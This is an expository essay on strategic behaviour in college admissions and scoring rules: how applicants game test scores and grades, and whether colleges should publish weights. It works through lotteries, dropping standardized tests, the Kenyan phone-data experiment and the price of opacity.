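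By this definition, publishing a rule does not by itself increase the burden. A qualified applicant ten points below the cutoff has the same ten points to gain whether or not she knows the rule. The burden rises only if the college expects more gaming after publication and raises its cutoff. Milli and colleagues expect people to gradually learn how to game a new rule, and suggest that an institution could tighten it gradually too.

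The proof is less helpful for choosing weights because it assumes that applicants can exchange a strength on one feature for an equally promising strength on another without extra effort or expense. Hu and colleagues object that a student cannot get a higher SAT score simply by accepting a weaker record of activities.

With separate cutoffs of 80 for advantaged applicants and 70 for disadvantaged ones, the university in the example would judge everyone correctly, but applicants would still spend money, with burdens of $2,500 and $1,250 respectively. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) finds that the difference in burden depends on both cutoffs and on how scores are distributed in each group. An American college could not set separate cutoffs by race.

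### Competition for a fixed number of places

Liu and colleagues showed that when applicants compete for a fixed number of places and effort is equally hard for everyone, effort doesn't change who is admitted. They then model unequal environments by multiplying each applicant's score by a factor for her surroundings, such as the quality of her school. Applicants end up ranked by skill times environment.

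Suppose two groups of equal size each have skill spread evenly from 0 to 100. The environment factor is 1 for the advantaged group and 0.8 for the disadvantaged group, and the college has places for 20 percent of applicants. An advantaged applicant then needs a skill of 71 to get in, and a disadvantaged one needs 89. Between those levels, only advantaged applicants get in. Above 89, applicants from both groups get in, but the disadvantaged ones have to work harder.

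The college could reduce the pressure by admitting at random from a larger group. The table compares strict ranking with two lotteries, again with a place worth $10,000. The costs of effort come from the functions Liu and colleagues use for illustration, in which effort has diminishing returns and its burden rises with the square of effort.

| | Top 20% get in | Lottery among the top 40% | Lottery among everyone |
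|---|---|---|---|
| Skill an advantaged applicant needs | 71 | 53 | None |
| Skill a disadvantaged applicant needs | 89 | 67 | None |
| Share of places that go to the disadvantaged group | 28% | 42% | 50% |
| Average skill of the class | 88 | 79 | 50 |
| Cost of effort, advantaged applicant with skill 95 | $3,100 | $500 | $0 |
| Cost of effort, disadvantaged applicant with skill 95 | $7,700 | $1,200 | $0 |

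A disadvantaged applicant with a skill of 95 gains more from an even chance of admission than from guaranteed admission. Under strict ranking, she puts in $7,700 of effort for a place worth $10,000, a gain of $2,300. In a lottery among the top 40 percent, she puts in $1,200 of effort for a chance worth $5,000, a gain of $3,800. An equally skilled advantaged applicant gains less under the lottery ($4,500) than under strict ranking ($6,900).

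Using a lottery usually hurts the college too. Liu and colleagues prove that no rule with a single lottery group gives it a higher-scoring class than strict ranking. However, a rule with more than one level of admission odds can do better if a few applicants are far ahead of the rest. These applicants can get in with little effort under strict ranking, but they compete with each other if the top ranks have better odds. Some randomness can also help a college that values a quality it cannot measure, such as creativity, because heavy competition over test scores draws applicants' effort away from that quality.

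A lottery reduces effort only if applicants know about it and believe the college will keep to it, so the college must publish it. But the college has a reason to break its promise. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed cutoff, the decision-maker could do better still by switching to another rule after people have responded. If a lottery has persuaded applicants not to game the test, their scores are an unusually good guide, and the college will be tempted to take the top scorers. The law may also forbid treating identical applicants differently. And when many colleges compete, each has little reason to forgo the top scorers for the benefit of the whole market.

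Braverman and Garg suggest making the scores themselves noisier, which a college cannot undo afterwards. In some of their examples, this improves accuracy and treats two groups more equally when one can raise its scores more easily than the other. Small differences matter most when a precise score has a fixed cutoff. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that an applicant just below the cutoff must spend resources to cross it, while a similarly qualified applicant just above it spends nothing.

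### Announced weights and lopsided applicants

Liu and colleagues also consider a college that announces weights on several skills. They solve the case where an hour of work is equally tiring in every subject and its returns never diminish. In that case, each applicant puts all her effort into one subject.

With a week's work, Ivo can add 9 points to his test score or 5 to his grades, while Jana can add 7.5 to either. If the test's weight, w, is 0.5 and grades get the rest, a week on the test adds 4.5 points to Ivo's index, and a week on either adds 3.75 to Jana's. Ivo ranks higher, although Jana is stronger on average. If the college lowers w to 0.3, both gain more by working on grades. Ivo then gains 3.5 points a week and Jana gains 5.25, so she ranks higher. Applicants are ranked by their best skill after weighting, not by their weighted average.

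This makes help with one subject very valuable. If Ivo could gain only 7 test points a week without his tutor, he would add 3.5 to his index at w = 0.5, and Jana would outrank him. In this example, publishing the weight has less effect than the weight itself. Ivo does best to work on the test whenever w is above 0.36, so announcing w = 0.5 changes his choice only if he had guessed a weight below 0.36.

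Liu and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary, and they have not studied several skills and unequal environments together. When returns diminish, as they do for Cara, applicants spread their effort, and the final ranking may not follow a simple rule.

### What a college loses by dropping the test

All these results give a college that cares about poorer applicants some reason to rely less on test scores. Milli and colleagues suggest that a university might reasonably drop a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the test adds very little accuracy. But a test can add more accuracy for some applicants than for others.

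*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2026) models a college that sees each applicant's preparation only through noisy signals, such as grades, recommendations and a test score. The college knows how noisy each signal is for each group and uses this to estimate preparation as well as it can. The noisier the signals, the closer its estimate is to the average.

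Suppose preparation averages 50 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10. Kai attends a school the college knows well, so his grades measure his preparation with a typical error of 10. Lena attends a school the college rarely sees applicants from, so her grades have a typical error of 20. The test has a typical error of 10 for both students. Both have grades of 80 and a test score of 80.

| | Kai | Lena |
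|---|---|---|
| College's estimate from grades alone | 65 | 56 |
| College's estimate from grades and test | 70 | 67 |

If half of all applicants come from schools like Lena's and the college has places for one in ten, it admits applicants whose estimates are above about 57 without the test and about 60 with it. Lena gets in only if the college sees her test score. Applicants from schools like hers get 25 percent of the places without the test and 45 percent with it, although they are as well prepared as the other half.

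The best weights also differ between applicants. In this example, the college should weight Kai's test score and grades equally (w = 0.5), but count Lena's test score four times as heavily as her grades (w = 0.8). A formula with one weight for everyone cannot do both. Moreover, at 0.8, the most informative weight for Lena, Cara led Hana by 6.4 because Cara could raise her test score more easily.

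If tutoring raises a group's average score, the college in this model knows by how much and subtracts that amount. A real college would have to estimate the difference and could not tell exactly who had been tutored. Garg and colleagues leave test preparation out of their model but mention it as a further barrier.

### Applicants who never take the test

A required test also keeps out everyone who doesn't take it. Garg and colleagues cite research by Joshua Hyman, who found that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college, another five would score that well but take neither the SAT nor the ACT. Garg and colleagues prove that dropping the test increases the disadvantaged group's share of places only if the fraction of that group able to take the test is below some threshold. In Lena's example, the threshold is about 39 percent when everyone in Kai's group can take the test.

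A college that cuts the test's weight w from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the advantage of tutoring and gives up information about applicants like Lena, but if it still requires a score, it gains no applicants who lack one. Some states have tried to remove this barrier by making every public school student take the SAT or ACT, paying the fee and holding the test at a convenient time.

Garg and colleagues also ran simulations based on students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin from 1992 to 1997. They used later college grades as the measure of preparation and divided students by how economically privileged their high schools were. Class rank was a noisier sign of later grades for students from less privileged schools than for other students, while the test was slightly less noisy for them. In each simulation, 10,000 applicants competed for 1,000 places. Half of the applicants came from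 less privileged schools, and only 40 percent of that half took the test. The percentages show the share of places that went to students from less privileged schools, and the numbers in brackets are the admitted students' average college grades.

| What the college sees besides the test | Who takes the test in less privileged schools | Test required | Test dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank | Those with the best chances | 40.8% (3.42) | 35.7% (3.33) |
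| Class rank | A random 40 percent | 23.7% (3.38) | 35.7% (3.33) |
| First-year college grades | Those with the best chances | 52.5% (3.76) | 52.4% (3.74) |
| First-year college grades | A random 40 percent | 29.4% (3.66) | 52.4% (3.74) |

First-year college grades are a very good signal, so a college that has them loses little by dropping the test, but almost no first-time applicants have such grades. The rows for class rank are closer to ordinary admissions. In those rows, dropping the test lowers the quality of the admitted class in both cases, and whether dropping it helps or hurts less privileged schools depends on who takes the test.

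Garg and colleagues present these results as examples, not as advice to Texas. Nearly every applicant in the data had a test score, so they had to use a hypothetical barrier to testing. They also could observe college grades only for students who had enrolled.

In this model, knowing the weights doesn't change how hard applicants study, but it does affect who takes the test. In the rows where those with the best chances take it, applicants can judge from the rest of their record whether taking the test is worthwhile. With class rank, that judgement raises the share of places for less privileged schools from 23.7 to 40.8 percent, with the same number of test-takers. Disclosure would help real applicants less than this, because they don't choose at random when the rule is secret. But a strong student at a school like Lena's may not take the test unless she knows how much a good score would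 help her.

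## What the admissions office loses when applicants respond

The admissions office loses information to gaming only when some applicants gain more from it than others. Suppose a college scores applicants only on their test score T, and they can raise T only by gaming. Each applicant gains w/c points, by the same rule as Cara. If w is 0.8 and c is 1/15 for everyone, all scores rise by 12 points. The ranking stays the same, and an office that expects the gaming can subtract 12 from every score.

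Now suppose 1/c is 20 for half of the applicants and 10 for the other half, regardless of preparation. At w = 0.8, the first half gain 16 points and the second half gain 8, so a score of 76 could belong to an applicant with a preparation of 60 or one with 68. The office can still subtract the average gain of 12, but each estimate will be 4 points too high or too low.

The size of this error depends on the weight, w. The value of 1/c is either 10 or 20, with an average of 15, so its variance is 25 and gaming adds 25w² to the variance of the scores. Suppose preparation is normally distributed with a variance of 100.

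| | No gaming | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that unequal gaming adds | 0 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Share of score variance due to preparation | 100% | 94% | 86% |
| Chance that the scores put two random applicants in the wrong order | 0% | 7% | 11% |
| Preparation of the top-scoring tenth, in points above the average applicant | 17.5 | 17.0 | 16.4 |

Even at w = 0.8, where some applicants gain twice as much as others, a college that admits the top tenth gets a class only about 1 point less prepared than it would without gaming. Most of the applicants it ranks wrongly are close to each other in preparation.

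Publishing the weight adds to this loss only if applicants had guessed too low. If they had guessed 0.5 and the college announces 0.8, the share of score variance due to preparation falls from 94 to 86 percent.

The example assumes that preparation and gaming ability are unrelated. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) expect them to go together in admissions testing, since richer families can provide both good schooling and help with the test. The applicants who gain most from gaming then tend to be those who were already ahead. The loss is smaller because gaming widens the gaps between applicants but changes their order less often.

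Gaming that raises everyone's score equally can also destroy information if the test has a maximum score. If everyone gains 12 points on a test that stops at 100, applicants who would have scored 90 and 96 both end up with 100. Colleges whose applicants score close to the SAT's maximum of 1600 are the most exposed to this problem.

### Higher stakes and more observers

In the example, differences in gaming ability account for 6 percent of the variance in scores at w = 0.5 and 14 percent at w = 0.8. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of preparation at the higher weight, because it is more likely to reflect a good tutor. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this effect in a general model where people differ in what they would do without any incentive and in how easily they can do more. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about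 what they would have done anyway.

A new user of a test can therefore make it less informative for existing users. Suppose a college gives the test a weight of 0.5, and then a scholarship fund starts rewarding the same scores just as strongly. Applicants now game the test as if the weight were 1. Gaming adds 25 to the variance instead of 6.25, and the share of variance due to preparation falls from 94 to 80 percent, although the college has changed nothing. The same reasoning suggests that the SAT will lose less information if one college among many publishes its weight than if they all do.

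### Why a college might use the test less than it could

Putting a smaller weight on a single score does not change how applicants rank, so for the next question we need a decision that depends on the size of the rating. Suppose the college awards scholarships in proportion to its estimate of each applicant's preparation. The estimate is w × T plus a constant, which the college sets so that its estimates are right on average. It wants to minimize the average squared error, which would be 100 if it ignored the scores and treated everyone as average.

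A naive college might estimate w from scores that students earned when nothing depended on them. Those scores match preparation exactly, so the college chooses a weight of 1. Applicants respond, and the following year its analysts find that a weight of 0.80 would have predicted preparation best. The college adopts 0.80, applicants game less, and the analysts recommend 0.86, then 0.84. The weight soon settles near 0.85. From then on, the analysts find each year that the weight the college is using predicts preparation best.

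Frankel and Kartik prove that the college can do better with a lower weight:

| Weight that the college announces and uses | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.00 |
| 0.85 | 15.23 |
| 0.77 | 14.08 |
| 0 | 100.00 |

At a weight of 0.85, the college makes the best use of the scores it receives. Lowering the weight slightly barely increases the error from underusing those scores, because the error changes little near its minimum, but it reduces gaming and makes the scores more informative. If the college lowers the weight to 0.77, the smallest error anyone could achieve with the scores falls from 15.23 to 12.94. The college loses 1.14 of this gain because it uses the scores less than it could.

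In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, where gaming ability varies as much as preparation does, the weight settles at 0.68, but the best weight to commit to is 0.59. When preparation and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is never more than about 21 percent below the one at which the process settles, however easy the test is to game. Their result therefore supports modestly reducing the weight on a gameable test rather than abandoning the test.

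The result can reverse if the college has a different goal. A student who is good at raising her test score may also be good at studying for university exams, so the college may want to admit people with a high 1/c. In the scholarship example, if 1/c makes up more than 38 percent of what the college is trying to predict, the college should commit to a weight above, rather than below, the one that yearly re-estimation would settle on for that goal. A college that wants applicants to study harder also has a reason to raise the weight, while one that worries about the time and money they spend has a reason to lower it further.

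### The temptation to raise the weight afterwards

Suppose the college announces a weight of 0.77 and applicants believe it. When their scores arrive, a weight of 0.87 would predict preparation best, cutting the error from 14.08 to 12.94. The applicants have finished preparing, so keeping the announced weight can no longer discourage gaming, and the college is tempted to switch. Braverman and Garg found the same temptation for a college that promises a lottery.

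An honest college could break its promise without meaning to. Its analysts would compare scores with later college grades, find that the test should have more weight, and recommend an increase. The recommendation would be correct for the students in the data, but applicants would start to game more once they learned of the increase. If the college accepted every such recommendation, its weight would gradually return to 0.85.

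Publication can help the college keep its promise. If it publishes the full formula and the cutoff, a rejected applicant can calculate her index and complain if it met the cutoff. An outside auditor can check every applicant's result in the same way. A college that keeps its weight secret can also choose 0.77, but applicants cannot check and will expect it to use whatever weight predicts best once the scores are in. In this model, the error is therefore 15.23 with a secret weight and 14.08 with a published weight that the college cannot easily change.

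Partial disclosure does less to keep a college from giving in to the temptation to count test scores more than it announced. The college can publish a low weight on the test, then let high scores sway readers more as they judge the rest of the file. Applicants who suspect this will prepare as if the test had the higher weight.

Frankel and Kartik point out that competition between colleges makes the lower weight harder to sustain. Suppose ten colleges all use 0.85, and applicants respond to the average weight. If one college cuts its weight to 0.77, the average falls only to 0.84 and gaming hardly changes. That college's error rises from 15.23 to 15.73 because it underuses scores that are nearly as distorted as before. If all ten cut their weights together, the error at each falls to 14.08. Frankel and Kartik conclude that accuracy may be lower when the college sector is more competitive,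 and that improving it could take government intervention or an agreement among colleges.

### Several features

Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends the analysis to several features, where how easily each person can distort each feature is private information. With more than one feature, a college can sometimes subtract the gaming even when applicants differ. Suppose Cara can game the test easily and another applicant can game grades easily. Cara might gain 10 test points and 5 grade points, while the other gains 5 and 10. At w = 0.5, each applicant's index rises by 7.5, so the college can subtract 7.5 from both. At w = 0.8, both game the test more and grades less, and Cara's index rises by 13.2 while the other applicant's rises by only 7.2. The college then can't correct for the gaming without knowing which applicant is which.

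Ball compares three arrangements, and in all of them applicants know how their features will count. In the first, the college sees every feature and predicts as well as it can. In the second, an intermediary combines the features and shows the college only the total, as the credit scorer FICO does for lenders. In the third, the college commits to a formula in advance.

The table shows the solution to one of Ball's examples, with the two features labelled test and grades. They are equally accurate before gaming, but applicants' ability to game varies twice as much for grades as for the test. The weights do not add up to 1 because a cautious prediction also gives some weight to the average applicant.

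| | Weight on test | Weight on grades |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody games | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| College sees both features | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| College sees only the total | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| College binds itself to a formula | 0.33 | 0.26 |

When the college sees only the total, the intermediary can give grades less weight than the college would want after applicants have gamed. A college that saw the grades separately would then raise their weight to 0.29, and applicants would anticipate this. The intermediary must also give the test slightly more weight than it deserves, so that the college will still take the total at face value.

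Committing to a formula lets the college lower both weights, and Ball proves that this further reduces the information lost to gaming. In this example, the commitment removes only about 5 percent of the prediction error that gaming adds. Most of that error comes from differences between applicants that no set of weights can remove.

In Ball's analysis, a feature should get less weight the more people differ in their ability to game it. A feature that everyone can inflate equally loses no information. For Chile, this means the rise in average grades matters less to universities than differences in how generously schools grade. To apply the result, a college would need to know how much gaming ability varies for each feature.

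### The Kenyan field experiment

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured this variation in Kenya and used it to design decision rules that account for gaming. The 1,557 participants were smartphone owners aged 18 or over who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. An app on their phones imitated those of digital lenders, which use people's phone activity to decide how much to lend them. It recorded more than 1,000 measures of calls, texts, app use, battery level and so on. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead.

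Every Wednesday participants could opt in to a new challenge, and a week later they received their earnings by mobile money. In some weeks their pay didn't depend on how they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their ordinary behaviour. In other weeks they faced the challenges described earlier, which paid them to change one kind of phone use.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) estimate in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th percentile, the same ratio as between the two halves of applicants in the scholarship example. People differed most on the behaviours that were easiest to change on average, such as sending texts. Ball's advice to put less weight on features that people can game unequally would therefore often mean putting less weight on features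 that are easy to game.

The last stage tested complete formulas. A typical challenge offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner". Other challenges rewarded people for using their phones like other types of person, such as someone intelligent or skilled with technology. The app calculated a weighted sum of at most three phone behaviours, and a higher sum earned a larger reward.

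In the experiment reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (online appendix), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) randomly assigned participants to a standard rule or one designed to account for gaming, and separately randomised whether the app showed the formula. When the formula was secret, participants learned only the target and the maximum reward. The others read the formula in everyday language, such as a deduction of 1 shilling for every 10 texts sent, and could move sliders to see how different behaviour would change their pay. After participants had seen the formula for a target, the researchers never gave them a secret challenge with the same target.

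The standard rules used LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps the features that best predict the target and drops the rest. It assumes that people won't change their ordinary behaviour. To build the gaming-aware rules, the researchers first predicted how each person would respond to a given set of weights, then chose the weights that would be most accurate after those responses. For income, the standard rule rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts and deducted money for outgoing texts. The gaming-aware rule dropped incoming texts, cut the deduction for outgoing texts by almost three quarters, and added a deduction for evening texts, which were harder to change.

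The researchers measured error as the typical difference between what a rule paid someone and what it should have paid, given that person's actual income, intelligence or other target. Averaged across all targets, the results were:

| | Typical error when secret | Typical error when public | Increase over the secret standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% (standard error 5.9 points) |
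| Rules built to expect gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 | 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points) |

Given the standard errors, the true loss could plausibly be about 11 to 35 percent for the standard rules and about 1 to 18 percent for the gaming-aware ones. Both losses are relative to the secret standard rule. The gaming-aware rule's error was 11 percent larger when the rule was public than when it was secret.

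Switching from the standard rules to the gaming-aware ones removed an estimated 59 percent of the loss from disclosure, with a standard error of 18.7 percentage points. When the formulas were public, the gaming-aware rules were 11 percent more accurate, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The results behind this average varied widely by target. For income, publishing the standard rule raised the error by only about 4 percent, from $3.55 to $3.68, which is well within the range of chance. Another target was the number of texts a person had sent in an earlier week, so the rule sometimes predicted phone use from phone use, and people could imitate the target directly.

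In this experiment, participants who could not see the formula often guessed wrongly about which behaviours to increase. Only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent when participants could see it.

### From phone data to admissions

The experiment is strong evidence that publishing a formula can make it less accurate, and that a designer who expects gaming can avoid part of the loss. The 23 percent figure itself doesn't carry over to admissions. Several differences suggest that a college would lose less:

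- Most applicants already know that higher test scores and grades help them, while few people would guess that a lender rewards outgoing calls.
- The researchers paid people according to the level of their result, so a standard rule made errors even if everyone gained equally. A college that ranks applicants would not notice an equal gain.
- Sending more texts does not make anyone richer or more intelligent, but studying for a test can improve an applicant's preparation.

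Other differences suggest that the loss would be larger in admissions. A college place is worth far more than $10, and applicants have years to respond instead of a week. Frankel and Kartik's results suggest that higher stakes would increase the loss. Also, even without gaming, the phone data explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, so gaming could not reduce their accuracy by much.

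A college could reuse the method more easily than the estimates. Björkegren and colleagues observed the same people for many weeks, whereas most applicants apply only once. But their average estimates of gaming costs were almost the same when they used only one week of rewarded behaviour per person. The obstacle for a college is that the method requires varying the weights at random. The college would have to tell some applicants that the test counted for 0.5 and others that it counted for 0.8, and then apply those weights to real decisions.

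Asking experts is cheaper but less reliable. The researchers also asked 171 people, some of them academics, to predict how Kenyans would change their phone use. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations where the formula was public, rules based on these predictions still did much better than the standard rule for income, but no better for intelligence. School counsellors might give a college a similarly rough idea of which features applicants can easily raise.

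In the researchers' simulations, dropping every gameable feature sometimes made predictions worse, because some of the easiest features to manipulate were also among the most informative. Giving those features a smaller weight kept part of that information. Re-estimating the weights after each round of gaming was also unreliable. In one simulation, the standard rule alternated between a high and a low weight on the same feature and never settled, unlike the college in the scholarship example.

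### When colleges compete through an imperfect score

Even without gaming, a single score limits what a college can achieve if the score measures something other than what the college wants. *The Impact of Competition on Outcomes of Score-Based College Admissions* (Bentley, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models applicants who differ in academic preparation and in soft skills such as communication. The two traits are unrelated, and the score combines them with random noise. Each college has its own view of how much each trait matters, but sees only the score.

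Suppose the score has no noise and gives academic preparation a weight of 0.7 and soft skills a weight of 0.3. One college values the traits in those proportions, and the other gives academic preparation 0.3 and soft skills 0.7. Each wants applicants in the top 16 percent by its own standard and admits anyone whose expected quality is that high.

| | College that values academics at 0.7 | College that values academics at 0.3 |
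|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants admitted | 16% | 8% |
| Average academic preparation, in standard deviations above the mean | 1.40 | 1.69 |
| Average soft skills, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Average quality by the college's own standard | 1.52 | 1.33 |

The second college wants communicators but gets the same mix of traits as the first, because it can only choose a cutoff on the same score. Since the score is a poor guide to what it wants, it sets a higher cutoff. Its students are stronger on both traits, but it admits half as many, and they rate lower on what it values than the first college's students do on what that college values. A college that publishes how much it values soft skills will not get more of them unless it also has a feature that measures them.

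When two colleges compete, one can enrol many more students by raising its cutoff slightly above its rival's. In the model, most students admitted by both colleges choose the more selective one. Suppose 1,000 students clear both cutoffs and 90 percent of them choose the more selective college. The college with the slightly lower cutoff enrols about 100 of them. If it raises its cutoff just above its rival's, it enrols about 900, and their average quality rises a little.

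A change in the test can have the same effect without any change in the colleges' standards. Suppose one college values academic preparation at 0.9 and its rival values it at 0.5, and both again look for the top 16 percent by their own standards. The first college has the higher cutoff as long as academic preparation counts for less than about 0.68 of the score. If the testing agency raises that share from 0.67 to 0.69, the rival has the higher cutoff instead, and most of the students with a choice move to it.

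Bentley and colleagues also consider colleges that see separate scores for the two traits. If the scores had no noise, a college that values academics at 0.6 could require each score, taken alone, to predict that an applicant meets its overall standard. Its minimums would then be 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for academic preparation and 1.8 for soft skills. If it valued academics at 0.7 instead, the minimums would be 1.1 and 2.5. The soft-skills minimum rises because the less the college values soft skills, the stronger they must be to make up for average academics.

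Few colleges would set minimums so mechanically, but the example shows why adding the features together usually works better. With a weighted sum, an outstanding academic score can make up for an ordinary interview, and the college admits students who are stronger in the trait it values more. A college that publishes separate minimums gives up that flexibility and lets applicants see whether its standards are higher than its rival's.

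## What applicants do when the weights are hidden

Applicants still act strategically when a college hides its weights. They have to divide their effort between the test and their grades, and they do so using guesses, rumours and advice. In the Kenyan experiment, participants who could not see the formula changed their phone use anyway, mostly in directions that the formula did not reward. How secrecy affects poorer applicants therefore depends on how their guesses compare with those of richer applicants.

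### Who guesses right

Suppose w is 0.8 and the college keeps it secret. Cara and Hana start level, but test points are twice as hard for Hana to gain as for Cara. The table shows how they finish under different beliefs about w.

| | Cara's lead in the index | Cara's lead in preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Both know that w is 0.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Both guess 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Cara knows, Hana guesses 0.4 | 8.8 | −1.6 |
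| Hana knows, Cara guesses 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

If both guess 0.4, Cara's lead is half as large as under publication. Defenders of secrecy have this case in mind. But if Cara has an adviser who knows the weight, she gains 16 test points while Hana gains 4. The 12-point difference adds 9.6 to Cara's lead in the index, and Hana recovers only 0.8 through extra grade points. Cara's lead is then larger than if the college had published the weight, even though Hana is now better prepared because she spent more of her effort on schoolwork.

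For any pair of beliefs,

Cara's lead = 14 × (weight Cara expects) − 6 × (weight Hana expects)

Cara's belief matters more because she can act on it more easily. If Hana guesses 0.4, secrecy widens Cara's lead whenever Cara expects a weight above about 0.63, so her adviser needs only a rough idea of the true weight. If Hana guesses 0.9 while Cara knows the weight, Cara's lead is 5.8, slightly less than under publication. Hana narrows the lead by practising more for the test, but the extra index points are worth less to her than the extra effort.

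Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) study a general version of this problem in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*. In their model, each applicant sees the true weights with random errors, which are larger when the college is more secretive. Some applicants assume that what they see is accurate. Their errors go in both directions, so the average gap in the index stays the same, but they waste effort. Suppose half of each group believes that w is 0.6 and the other half believes that it is 1. Applicants like Cara still lead by 6.4 on average. Each of them loses the equivalent of 0.6 index points through misdirected effort, while each applicant like Hana loses 0.4, because people who can change their scores more easily go further in the wrong direction.

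Avasarala and colleagues show that, with enough blurring, the richer group can end up worse off than the poorer one after subtracting the cost of effort. That cannot happen in Cara and Hana's case. When both know the weight, Cara is 3.2 points ahead after costs. Because a weight must lie between 0 and 1, even the widest possible scatter of beliefs around an average of 0.8 reduces her lead only to 2.4 points.

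Other applicants in the model are more cautious and combine what they see with what they believed before. They act on

earlier guess + γ² / (γ² + σ²) × (what they see − earlier guess)

Here γ measures how unsure the applicants were at first, and σ measures how blurred the new information is. If both applicants had guessed 0.4 and γ equals σ, they move, on average, halfway to the true weight and act as if w were 0.6. Cara's lead in the index is then 4.8, halfway between its values under complete secrecy and under publication.

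The gap after costs can follow a different pattern. If applicants were very unsure of the rule beforehand, the gap is smallest under partial disclosure, because vague information leads richer applicants to waste more effort than poorer ones. Avasarala and colleagues argue that a college that cares about fairness therefore has a reason to withhold some information. That reason is weak, because both groups in the model do best, after costs, when they know the whole rule, so the college would be narrowing the gap by making both groups worse off.

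### Learning the rule from other applicants

Applicants who cannot see the weights can try to infer them from the results of people they know. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021), applicants see the records and ratings of earlier applicants from their own group and estimate the weights that best explain those ratings.

This method works only for features on which a group's members differ. At a school where some students take an advanced physics course and others don't, applicants can see how much it helps. If nobody at Hana's school has ever taken one, she cannot learn from her classmates' results how much it counts, so in the model she plays safe and puts no effort into it.

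Bechavod and colleagues give an example with three features. One more point on the first or second feature raises a person's real quality by 2/3, and one more point on the third raises it by 1/3. One group can learn only about the first and third features, and the other only about the second and third. The decision-maker chooses weights of a fixed overall size to get the most total real improvement from the two groups.

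| Weights on the three features | What the groups know | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their real value | Two features each | 1.11 |
| Equal | Two features each | 1.15 |
| In proportion to their real value | All three features | 2.00 |

When the rule is hidden, the college does best to give the third feature as much weight as the others, although it matters only half as much, because it is the only one that both groups understand. A hidden rule can therefore lead a well-meaning college away from the weights that best predict quality. If the college could tell everyone the rule, it could use those weights and get much more improvement.

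The groups in this example improve equally, but groups usually improve by different amounts. Bechavod and colleagues prove that when effort is equally hard for both groups, the gap in improvement is at most the difference between the parts of the accurate rule that each group can see. They also simulated the process with real records, including those of Taiwanese credit card customers. The gap in improvement between customers aged 25 or under and older customers was about seven times as large as the gap between customers with more and less education. These figures depend on assumptions about who learns from whom, because the researchers had no data on how the customers learned.

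A group can become less prepared under a hidden rule designed to help both groups. This can happen only if the groups differ in how work on one feature affects the effort needed for another. If the only difference is that every kind of effort is twice as hard for one group, both groups improve or stay as they were. In the model, neither group gets worse if everyone knows the rule and the weights match the features' real value.

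Real applicants have less information than those in the model. They learn who got in but not what rating each person received, and an admission may have depended on an essay they never saw. A counsellor who has followed hundreds of applications to the same college can still find a pattern, but a student whose school sends someone there only every few years has too few cases to find one.

### When secrecy makes decisions less accurate

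Poor guesses can also hurt the college. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as a rule's error rate when it is hidden minus its error rate when it is public. If this difference is positive, the decision-maker would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

To see how the loss can become large, suppose applicants are qualified if they would score at least 60 without tutoring, and untutored scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Any applicant will buy up to 20 points of tutoring if she thinks it will get her in. A college that expects this sets its cutoff at 80, while one that doesn't sets it at 60. The table shows the share of applicants that each college judges wrongly.

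| Cutoff | Applicants know it | Applicants think it is 2 points lower | Applicants think it is 2 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 60 | 20% | 0% | 18% |

With a public cutoff of 80, every qualified applicant who starts below 80 buys enough tutoring to reach it, and unqualified applicants can't reach it. If applicants think the cutoff is 78, those who start between 58 and 78 buy only enough tutoring to reach 78, and the college rejects them all. Those who start between 78 and 80 think they are safe and buy none, so the college rejects them too. A 2-point mistake therefore keeps out every qualified applicant who starts below 80.

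In the second row, secrecy helps a college that sets its cutoff at 60 without allowing for tutoring. If the cutoff is public, unqualified applicants use tutoring to reach it and are admitted. If it is hidden and they aim 2 points too low, their tutoring fails and the college judges everyone correctly. Secrecy can therefore improve decisions when the cutoff doesn't allow for tutoring, but worsen them when it already does.

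Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, secrecy changes results only by making the college reject applicants it would have accepted under a public rule. Some of these applicants may be unqualified. But if their share of all applicants is more than twice the public rule's error rate, most of them must be qualified, so secrecy raises the college's error rate, which the paper calls a positive "price of opacity".

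Researchers used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other, to test the effect of hiding a decision rule. They treated Prosper's risk ratings as correct and simulated how applicants would change their records in response to a rule designed to account for gaming. When each applicant had only a few earlier decisions to learn from, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 decisions each, far more than any real applicant would see, hiding it still raised the error rate by about 4 points.

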